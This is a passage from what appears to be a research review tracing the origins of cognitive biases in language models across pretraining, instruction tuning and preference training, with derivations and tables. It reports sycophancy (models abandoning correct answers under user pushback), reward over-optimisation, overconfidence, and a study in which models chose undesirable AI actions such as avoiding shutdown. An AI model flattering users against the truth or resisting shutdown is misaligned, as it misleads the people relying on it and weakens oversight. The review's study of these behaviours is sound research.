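| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
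| Information bias | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Framing and belief bias follow the base model, as the overall conclusion suggests. Loss aversion follows the tuning data. All six models tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher than all six tuned on Flan, though the smallest gap was only 0.01. Information bias is large in only one combination of base model and tuning data, but the individual T5 models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.38, 0.38 and 0.13, so this could easily be chance.

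Even the result for framing depends on the shortcuts. The developers' original Flan-T5 scored 0.44 for framing and the original tuned OLMo scored 0.35, which reverses the order of the two base models. LoRA might favour the base model because it leaves the original weights in place and limits how far tuning can change their effect. A smaller Flan dataset could also have less influence than the full one.

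The comparison also depends on how much the base models and datasets differ. Pretraining will look important if the two base models are very different and the two datasets are similar, and unimportant in the reverse case. OLMo and T5 differ in their training text and in how their tokenisers split it. OLMo learned to predict the next token, whereas T5 learned to fill in deleted passages and has a separate component for reading the input. Any of these differences could have caused the difference in framing. Llama-2 and Mistral are closer to each other in design, so their training text is a more likely explanation for that pair, but six models are too few to establish it.

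Cross-tuning also can't distinguish imitation from incomplete learning, because either kind of bias should stay with the base model. For example, OLMo's belief-bias score stayed negative with both datasets, so it seems to come from the base model. But people's belief bias is positive, so imitation is an unlikely explanation for this score, which is one of the clearest pretraining effects in the experiment.

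### When the base model and the data interact

The base model and the data often may not contribute separately to a bias, but asking how much of the bias comes from pretraining assumes that they do. The scores below are made up for illustration.

| | Dataset X | Dataset Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Base model B | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Going from A and X to B and Y raises the score by 0.50. Changing only the base model raises it by 0.05, and so does changing only the dataset, which leaves 0.40 that belongs to neither. Now start from B and Y instead. Changing either ingredient back lowers the score by 0.45, so the two together seem to account for 0.90, more than the whole difference. The missing 0.40 is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of the dataset depends on the base model:

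(0.55 − 0.10) − (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.40

Averaging the two starting points gives each ingredient 0.25, but this equal split depends on which datasets the researchers included. Adding a third dataset with the same scores as X would lower the base model's average effect to (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.45)/3, or about 0.18, even though the base models would not have changed.

Latent bias, as Itzhak and colleagues describe it, would produce this kind of interaction. If pretraining gives base model B a hidden tendency that only instruction dataset Y brings out, then pretraining and the instruction data both caused the bias. A developer can still usefully ask which change would remove the bias, and in this example replacing either the base model or the dataset would.

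### Following one model through its training stages

Some developers release a copy of the model after each stage of training. Successive copies differ only by the stage between them, so comparing them shows more precisely when a bias appeared than comparing the base model with the final one. The OLMo family is the main source of such copies.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) studies a mistake about probability. In each prompt, a user describes a harmless task and a harmful one and says that a coin toss will decide which to request, but the message breaks off just before the result. Heads and tails should be equally likely, but many tuned models give a higher probability to whichever side leads to the harmless task. The score is the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, averaged over 400 prompts that vary the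 order of the tasks and which side of the coin is assigned to each.

In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the chat-tuned version, this score stayed flat from the base model through instruction tuning and then jumped at the DPO stage. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, left the score unchanged with plain-text prompts and raised it further with chat-format prompts. The reasoning version, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same sequence of stages, but its score stayed near the base model's throughout.

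DPO was therefore not enough to create the bias. Nguyen points to the preference data. The comparisons for Instruct rank chat responses, while those for Think contrast outputs from a strong and a weak reasoning model. This explanation is plausible, but Nguyen did not swap the two datasets to test whether the data alone makes the difference. Imitation of wishful thinking in pretraining text seems unlikely, since the base model hardly shows the bias. The bias looks more like a side effect of rewarding harmless behaviour.

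Other weaknesses are already present before preference training. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports how well OLMo 3 distinguished good evidence from bad after each stage of post-training. Its score for telling sound method descriptions from incoherent ones was +0.44 after instruction tuning, fell to +0.39 after DPO and reached +0.61 by the end. Its score for telling genuine statistics from fabricated ones was only +0.02 after instruction tuning and +0.06 at the end. Preference training and reinforcement learning did little to correct this weakness. The comparison starts after instruction tuning, so it doesn't show whether the base model had the same problem.

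**Social bias**

Social stereotypes appear much earlier. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed them through more than 780 saved copies of open models. It measured how often a model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a matching sentence without the stereotype. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared within the first 7% of pretraining, and the overall score changed little in later stages.

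They also found some evidence of where the bias came from. For each pair of sentences, they calculated whether the stereotyped words appeared near each other in the pretraining text more often than the alternatives did. The model tended to give a more stereotyped response to pairs with a stronger association in the text. This correlation was absent at the start of training and consistently present from step 2,000 onwards, as expected if the model was learning the stereotypes from the text.

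Cognitive biases may not develop in the same way as stereotypes do. A stereotype can be a simple association that a model picks up as it learns which words occur together, but a framing effect is a difference between answers to two prompts, which the frequency of any one word pair would not predict. Yahia and colleagues also relied on the probabilities that models assigned to given sentences, which may reveal little about what a tuned model says in conversation. They tried a test with written answers, but the smaller models favoured particular answer letters, which made their scores unreliable.

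Seeds mattered in pretraining too. Ten copies of Pythia, an open model with 410 million parameters, differed only in their seeds. Their overall scores on one benchmark were within 4 percentage points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs.

### Tracing answers to training documents

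Because OLMo's training text is public, researchers can search it for the source of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds passages of a response that appear word for word in the training data, which runs to trillions of tokens. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied this kind of search to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B and found few matches, most of them in the reasoning around a judgement rather than in the judgement itself.

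This suggests that the model didn't copy its verdicts from particular documents, but it doesn't rule out imitation. A model can learn a human tendency from thousands of documents without repeating a phrase from any of them. A match also doesn't prove that a document caused the answer, since the model might have given the same answer without it. Searching for matches is even less useful for a cognitive bias. If a model sets a budget of 50% without an anchor and 70% with one, neither number is distinctive enough to trace to a source.

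Other methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, whether or not the wording matches. These might identify documents that contribute to anchoring, but *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view. Researchers would still have to retrain the model without those documents to confirm that they matter.

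### Adding and removing pretraining text

Researchers have studied several other behaviours by changing the pretraining text and retraining models, and their experiments show what a removal test for cognitive biases would require.

An experiment that removes biased training data needs a control for the amount of text removed. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) studied a small pretraining collection in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping these sentences reduced the model's social bias significantly and made its general performance slightly worse. Dropping the same number of other sentences harmed performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the content of the toxic sentences mattered. When the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced Llama's own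 biases.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, took early checkpoints of OLMo 2, edited the next batch of training documents and repeated that part of the training. In documents that mentioned a stereotypically male or female profession, they swapped the gender of the pronouns. This reduced gender bias in both the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models.

Nadkarni and colleagues used the same approach to study how models learn facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Removing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact made the models less likely to learn it, but accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points above a simple baseline. To stop the learning completely, they had to remove every document that mentioned either half, which was up to 44% of the batch. Text that teaches anchoring would be harder to find than text that teaches a simple fact,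 because it has no names to search for, so researchers could easily miss much of it. If the bias persisted after such a removal, that would therefore be only weak evidence against imitation.

The effects of removing a source are also hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit reduced gender bias on both of their benchmarks, but racial bias rose on one and fell on the other.

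**Text about AI**

In the largest of these experiments, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying the text about AI in their training data. They asked each model to choose between a desirable and an undesirable action by an AI assistant, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the undesirable action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave badly raised it to 51%, while adding documents about AI systems that behave well cut it to 9%. The added documents made up only about 1% of the training data.

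Tice and colleagues also tested 1,503 questions for which they had written no matching documents. The examples of good behaviour still reduced undesirable choices from 40% to 6%. The examples of bad behaviour had no effect, so they may influence choices only in scenarios like those in the documents.

They then gave all four models the same post-training. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI remained the best, but the one trained on text about badly behaved AI now made fewer undesirable choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in later training. Whatever the reason, pretraining and post-training interacted, and someone who tested only the finished models would have concluded that the examples of bad behaviour had helped.

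**Loss aversion without human text**

None of those experiments tested cognitive biases. In the closest one that did, which was much smaller, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a model with 10 million parameters on a million equations and no human text (*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*). The equations were of the kind used to calculate a gamble's expected payoff, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. In one version of the data, all probabilities and amounts were equally common. In another, they were as common as in everyday life, based on English phrases about probability and on payments from UK bank accounts.

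Zhu and colleagues then examined how the models represented each amount internally. In the model trained on numbers at their everyday frequencies, the representations changed more steeply for losses than for gains, as in loss aversion. In the best-fitting curve, a loss counted 1.4 times as much as a gain of the same size, compared with about 2.25 times in people. The model trained on equally common numbers had fewer human-like distortions.

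The model can't have copied this pattern from people who showed loss aversion, because it had seen only equations. A similar pattern in an ordinary base model is therefore not necessarily imitation, and could come from how often different numbers appear in its training text.

However, the arithmetic model never made a choice. To link it to behaviour, Zhu and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted people's choices from the model's internal representations. The regression explained 70.8% of the variation in a large set of risky choices when the training numbers had their everyday frequencies and 69.3% when they were equally common, so realistic frequencies added little. Because the regression was fitted to human choices, some of the match with people may come from the regression rather than the arithmetic training. To show that the model itself was loss averse, they would have had to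 let it choose between gambles.

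## How preference training can create or enlarge a bias

Preference training makes a language model more likely to give responses that raters, or a reward model fitted to their choices, score highly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. A short derivation shows what a perfectly trained model would produce with this penalty, and how preference training could create a bias or enlarge an existing one. Preference training may have created the coin-toss bias that Nguyen saw appear at the DPO stage.

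### What a perfectly trained model produces

Let x be a prompt and y a response. The reference model, usually the instruction-tuned one, gives that response with probability π_ref(y|x), and the model in training gives it with probability π(y|x). The reward is r(x,y). Training looks for the π that maximises

average of r(x,y) − β × average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

where both averages are over the responses that the model in training produces. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets how much a departure from the reference model costs.

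To find the best π, define a candidate

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. After substituting that into the objective, π_ref cancels and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β × average of log[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)]

Training can't change the first term. The second subtracts β times another Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the total is highest when that divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The best model is therefore

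π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

At the optimum, the odds of response a over response b equal the reference model's odds multiplied by exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β). If β is 0.5 and a's reward is one point higher than b's, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and an even split becomes 88 to 12. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. Real training only approximates it, because developers have a limited number of comparisons and models of limited size.

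Preference training can increase a bias in three ways:

- Rater bias: raters favour biased responses, and the reward model learns to score them highly.
- Over-optimisation: raters have no such preference, but the reward model overrates some poor responses by mistake, and training makes those responses common.
- Sharpening: the reward favours whatever the reference model already finds likely, which strengthens its existing leanings.

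Over-optimisation can enlarge a bias that lighter training would reduce. Suppose a user states something false, and the reference model agrees half the time and corrects them half the time. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Most agreeing responses get 0, but one in twenty gets 4 because the reward model overrates its warm tone. Agreement gets only 0.2 on average, so light training (β = 4) reduces it from 50% to 46%. Stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 58%. At β = 0.5 it reaches 95%, and nearly all the agreeing responses have the overrated tone.

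These numbers are invented, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that such reversals can occur. Under light training, the direction of change depends on which kind of response has the higher average reward, but under heavy training a few responses with extreme scores can determine it. One way to tell over-optimisation from rater bias is to show raters the responses that have become common. If the raters still prefer them, the cause is their taste rather than errors in the reward model.

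### Typicality bias

Sharpening needs a reward that rises with the reference model's own probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters supply one, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model it as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the response's real usefulness and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Since exp(α log π_ref/β) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, the formula for the best model becomes

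π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

Suppose two responses are equally useful, the reference model prefers one by 60 to 40, and α/β = 2, so the exponent is 3. Since 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064, the preferred response's share becomes 0.216/(0.216 + 0.064), or about 77%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues use this effect to explain why a chatbot asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. Many jokes are about equally good, so familiarity determines which one the chatbot tells.

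The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It is based on 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. However, two equally correct responses may still differ in quality, and the more typical one may simply be clearer. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so dividing them by a developer's β doesn't give the exponent.

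Sharpening can raise or lower a bias score. Suppose a model chooses a sure gain 60% of the time and the matching gamble 40% of the time, for a score of +0.20. With an exponent of 3, the shares become 77% and 23%, and the score rises to +0.54. If the original shares were 90% and 70%, they would become 99.9% and 92.7%, and the score would fall from +0.20 to +0.07. Sharpening enlarges a bias most when the biasing element moves the model's share from one side of 50% to the other.

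Raising the sampling temperature flattens a model's probabilities, so it should partly undo sharpening. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a higher temperature reduced tuned models' tendency to overuse certain numbers when scoring text. This is only weak evidence that sharpening caused the tendency, because a higher temperature flattens any uneven distribution, whatever its cause.

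### A test for sharpening

The formula suggests a way to tell a sharpened bias from a new one. This test is a derivation, not a published finding. Let p be the probability of one of two answers and let L = log[p/(1 − p)] be its log-odds. If preference training only sharpens, it multiplies the log-odds by a constant, γ = 1 + α/β:

L_tuned = γ L_ref

If the reward instead favours one answer over the other by a fixed amount, it adds a constant, δ, equal to the difference in reward divided by β:

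L_tuned = L_ref + δ

The table compares sharpening with γ = 3 and a shift with δ = 0.81, which multiplies the odds by 2.25.

| Reference model's probability | After sharpening | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 60% | 77% | 77% |
| 80% | 98% | 90% |

A question where the reference model gives one answer 60% can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict 77%. Questions near 50% are the most useful because sharpening doesn't change an even split, so any preference that appears there must come from something else.

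For a cognitive bias, the quantity of interest is D, the log-odds in the treatment minus the log-odds in the control. If training both sharpens and shifts, then

D_tuned = γ D_ref + (δ_treatment − δ_control)

A general preference for one answer, such as a tendency to say "no", adds the same amount to both conditions, so it cancels out of D, the difference between them. If the reference model has no bias, D_ref is zero and sharpening can't create a bias. If it has some bias, researchers can estimate the sharpening factor γ from the control questions and check whether D grew by more than that factor.

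The test cannot separate rater bias from over-optimisation, since both add a shift. Rewards also differ between questions, so researchers would need to test many questions, and noisy measurements of L_ref would make γ look smaller than it is. The right comparison is with the model just before preference training, not the base model.

One result looks too extreme for sharpening alone to explain. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that tuned models gave the same option in over 94% of calls when they were supposed to pick each option with equal probability. In some cases, the log-odds of the favourite exceeded 14, or about 1.2 million to one. Sharpening would need an exponent of about 35 to produce this from a 60 to 40 preference, and no exponent could produce it from an even split. Either the models already leaned heavily toward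 one option or post-training added a shift.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. It counts as a cognitive bias when the user's opinion affects the answer but provides no evidence.

Early studies disagreed about the source of sycophancy, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) also found sycophancy in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, and more after instruction tuning. But the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2023) repeated part of Perez's test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

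Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that human raters and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic response, and that a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. A rater may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but they did not test this.

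Researchers measured how often reward models favour agreement. For each of many questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward increased sycophancy, and taking more samples increased it further. On the other prompts, the same procedure reduced sycophancy. Rater bias can therefore produce sycophancy, but optimising for the reward reduced it on most prompts.

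**How much is there before preference training**

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at different stages of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user argued against it. Another measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. A third checked whether its advice validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

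| Test | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
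| Sycophantic advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is not the main cause of sycophancy, and they stress that instruction-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models. That percentage understates the increase from preference training on the opinion test, where the neutral score is 50%, not zero. Tülu 3 rose from 34.8 to 42.0 points above neutral, an increase of about a fifth. Still, the base models were already well above neutral, and the largest increases in sycophantic advice came between the base model and the end of instruction tuning.

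Yao and colleagues explain some of the disagreement by separating two behaviours in 13 open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first, which they call deference, occurs when a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", moves the model toward B. Every base model showed it, and the base models ranked sources much as their tuned versions did, giving a professor more weight than an unreliable stranger. This could be sensible use of evidence. But merely writing "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so much of the deference could be simple repetition, as with the anchors in the Gandhi question.

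The other behaviour is capitulation, in which a model gives a correct answer but drops it after the user objects. Yao and colleagues tested this with the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models they could test mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept the ones they had held most firmly. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

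Yao and colleagues measured how far the model's own answer led the suggested one in log-odds, and how much of that lead a claim removed. Sharpening multiplies every difference in log-odds by the same factor, so it never changes which answer comes first. Post-training increased models' typical lead over the runner-up answer by a factor of about two to twenty, which looks like sharpening, but sharpening could not turn a model that keeps its answers into one that drops them. Post-training must therefore have added capitulation, although the addition need not come from preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, capitulation was highest right after instruction tuning and DPO lowered it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

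Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found capitulation earlier in training. They inserted a moral verdict as the model's own first answer and then had the user disagree. In the OLMo 3 7B base model, the disagreement raised the probability of a reversal by 54 percentage points more than a neutral message did. The model may never have given the inserted verdict on its own, which could make it easier to reverse than the correct answers in the study by Yao and colleagues. The developers had also added instruction-style text to the last part of pretraining, so this base model had already learned from examples of how assistants respond. Soon after that text was added, the effect jumped from 24 to 59 points.

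Across 29 training histories, post-training raised or lowered the rate of this kind of capitulation by a median of 11 points, but it had a much larger effect on which questions a model gave in on. The base model's pattern predicted little of the released model's, beyond what its answers without pressure already predicted. The pattern just after DPO predicted most of the released model's pattern. Preference training can therefore have a large effect even when the average hardly changes.

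**Sycophancy without sycophantic examples**

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of DPO on OLMo 3 7B. After the model correctly answered 1,000 factual questions, the researchers challenged its answers with one-line replies such as "Are you sure?". The share of answers it wrongly changed rose from 12% after instruction tuning to 32% after DPO. A similar test by Yang and colleagues showed a rise of only 3.3 points, but it used increasingly forceful arguments, and the model was already giving in 60% of the time before DPO.

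This increase came from preference pairs written by models, not from human raters. For about half of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write every preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, write every rejected response. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models using different pairs of writer models. The log of the ratio between the two writer models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

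The formula shows why this can happen. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is log(p_preferred/p_rejected), the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two writers give to a response. Substituting this gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [p_preferred(y|x)/p_rejected(y|x)]^(1/β)

Training therefore favours anything the preferred writer does more often than the other, including habits the developers never meant to reward. In this data, preferred and rejected responses agreed with the user about equally often (5.9% and 6.4%), and removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a similar search of the same data, which also failed to trace the sycophancy to particular examples.

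Both Blank and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly reduced the rate at which Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers. Tülu 3's developers had drawn responses from a wider pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled that rate. Three of the four increases in Yang and colleagues' table are also in OLMo 3. Whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic seems to depend on how developers construct the comparisons.

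### Overconfidence

A model can be overconfident in its wording, by stating a doubtful answer flatly, or in its probabilities, by giving 95% to answers that are right 70% of the time. The evidence that rewards cause overconfidence is stronger for wording than for probabilities.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked nine chat models from 2023 to answer exam questions and indicate how certain they were. When the models expressed certainty, an average of 47% of their answers were wrong. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and so did an instruction-tuned GPT-3. The versions with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt. People are often overconfident too, but the base versions did not show this tendency, so it did not come straight from pretraining text.

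Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets of comparisons and a reward model trained on them. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so raters preferred plain statements to both. The reward model had learned a much stronger version of this preference. Its scores for answers about capital cities averaged 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty, and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. With β = 1, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful wording would multiply the odds of the plain version by about 360.

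The raters may have had good reason to reject many of the doubtful responses. On the exam questions, answers that expressed doubt were right only 32% of the time, so a rater who chose the more accurate response would often reject them. The reward model would then be partly at fault for penalising the wording instead of the error. Either way, the result matters to users, because participants in another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on explicit claims of certainty.

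Overconfidence in probabilities could come from sharpening alone. Suppose a base model gives 70% to its preferred answer on a set of two-option questions and is right on 70% of them. Sharpening with an exponent of 3 raises its confidence to 93% without changing any answer, so it is still right 70% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their tuned versions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.06 in the base models and 0.22 in the tuned ones with their usual chat format. Most of the increase remained without that format. Accuracy also rose by about four points, which sharpening alone can't explain. The tuned models had also been through several kinds of post-training, so preference training may be responsible for only part of the change.

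Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models report less confidence in an answer when it is presented as the user's. They placed each of the four possible answers to a question either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers in the model's own turn, depending on how they asked. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. Only one of the four answers can be correct, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%, but for answers in its own turn the total was between 198% and 315%.

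This seems to contradict sycophancy, which should make a model trust the user's answer more. But the user only supplied a question "with answer" and never claimed to believe the answer, so the model had little opinion to defer to. For some measurements, the wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had grounds to give. That would often be a fair inference, but here the researchers had chosen the answers. They did not test base models for this effect, so it may not come from post-training.

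### Classifying biases that come from the reward

Rewards have been faulty in practice because raters dislike answers that express doubt. This bias comes from humans, but the model learned it from the reward rather than by copying human text, so it counts as an optimisation failure.

When preference training sharpens a bias that the base model already had, the result is part imitation and part optimisation failure. If a base model copied a bias of +0.20 from human text and preference training raised it to +0.54, 0.20 is imitation and the other 0.34 comes from the reward. The enlarged bias would still point in the human direction and might respond to the same conditions as it does in people, so it could easily be mistaken for pure imitation. Finding a bias in the base model therefore doesn't rule out a contribution from the reward.

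The classification also affects what a remedy can achieve. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop preference training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty on responses that agree with a false claim. Even if this worked perfectly, the model would keep any sycophancy it had before preference training.

Those earlier stages may carry over the effects of another model's preference training, as Qwen2.5's pretraining data may have done. Yang and colleagues note that much of the instruction data for the models they studied came from strong commercial models that had been through preference training.

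## Biases produced by the prompt and the conversation

A model can look loss averse in one conversation and indifferent to losses in the next without any change to its weights. Training and architecture determine how the model reacts to a given prompt, so any effect of the prompt or conversation also depends on them.

A prompt can produce a bias in at least three ways. The model may copy behaviour that the prompt describes, draw poor conclusions from a record of past choices and rewards, or react to the position or frequency of a piece of text regardless of its meaning. Role instructions are also part of the prompt, but they change whose answer the model is giving.

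### Copying reported behaviour

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct that the exchange rate was 1:1 but that people treat the currencies differently, for example preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Each model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. In half of the sessions, Tanas were the popular currency instead.

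In 37.5% of sessions, the models chose a sure 10 over the lottery in the popular currency but not in the other one. The lottery is also worth 10, so this choice loses nothing, and it could be sensible if a popular currency is easier to spend. When the sure amount was 5, half the lottery's value, the models still showed the same pattern in 17.0% of sessions.

A second experiment reversed the amounts, so that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would take 12 units over 11 of equal value, so these choices reveal no preference for Tenits. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred a human preference in its explanations in every session. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy behaviour without working out what it implies. However, the prompt still included the statement that people treat the currencies differently, with the choices as examples.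 A careful reader might also conclude from that statement that people favour Tenits. Repeating the experiment without it would show whether the models misread the choices or relied on the statement.

The third experiment was about loss aversion. The models read about an invented study in which people could accept or refuse coin tosses that paid $6 on one side and cost between $2 and $7 on the other. The people in the study were either loss averse or gain seeking, and there were either 43 or 10,583 of them. The models then decided whether to accept the same tosses. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated how heavily each model weighed losses as

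λ = ½ × (6/smallest loss refused + 6/largest loss accepted)

A model that risks $4 but not $5 scores (6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35. A score near 1 means losses and gains count about equally.

| Model | Loss-averse people, 10,583 | Loss-averse people, 43 | Gain-seeking people, 10,583 | Gain-seeking people, 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

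Both models followed the people they had read about, and the size of the sample made no significant difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as another sign of shallow copying, because a small sample may reflect chance. But 43 people are enough to tell these two groups apart. In the loss-averse group, 40% accepted the toss that risked $5, against 80% in the gain-seeking group. With 43 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is √[(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2)/43], or about 0.10, so the difference is about four standard errors. A good statistician would also treat the small sample much like the large one, so a sample of five would have been a better test.

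In the last experiment, the models read abstracts of real research on loss aversion. With no abstract, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09. It was 1.79 after an abstract that reported an average λ of 1.96 in people, and 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. A λ of 1.79 is roughly the score of someone who would risk $3 but not $4 to win $6. The full papers had a smaller effect (1.52 against 1.08), and so did the abstracts when Qwen read them (1.17 against 1.05).

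**What the abstracts can show about origins**

Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies, since models adopt loss aversion even when the papers describe it as a bias. But they instructed the models to answer using *only* the information provided. A model given an abstract on loss aversion has little else on which to base a decision about a coin toss, so GPT-4o may simply have been following instructions.

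The experiment with the invented study had no such instruction, and the models still copied what they read. The reported behaviour moved GPT-4o's λ by less than 0.2 and Qwen's by about 0.8, whereas the abstracts moved them by 0.74 and 0.12. Compliance therefore can't explain all of the copying, though it may explain much of GPT-4o's score of 1.79. The comparison is rough because the texts also differed between the two experiments.

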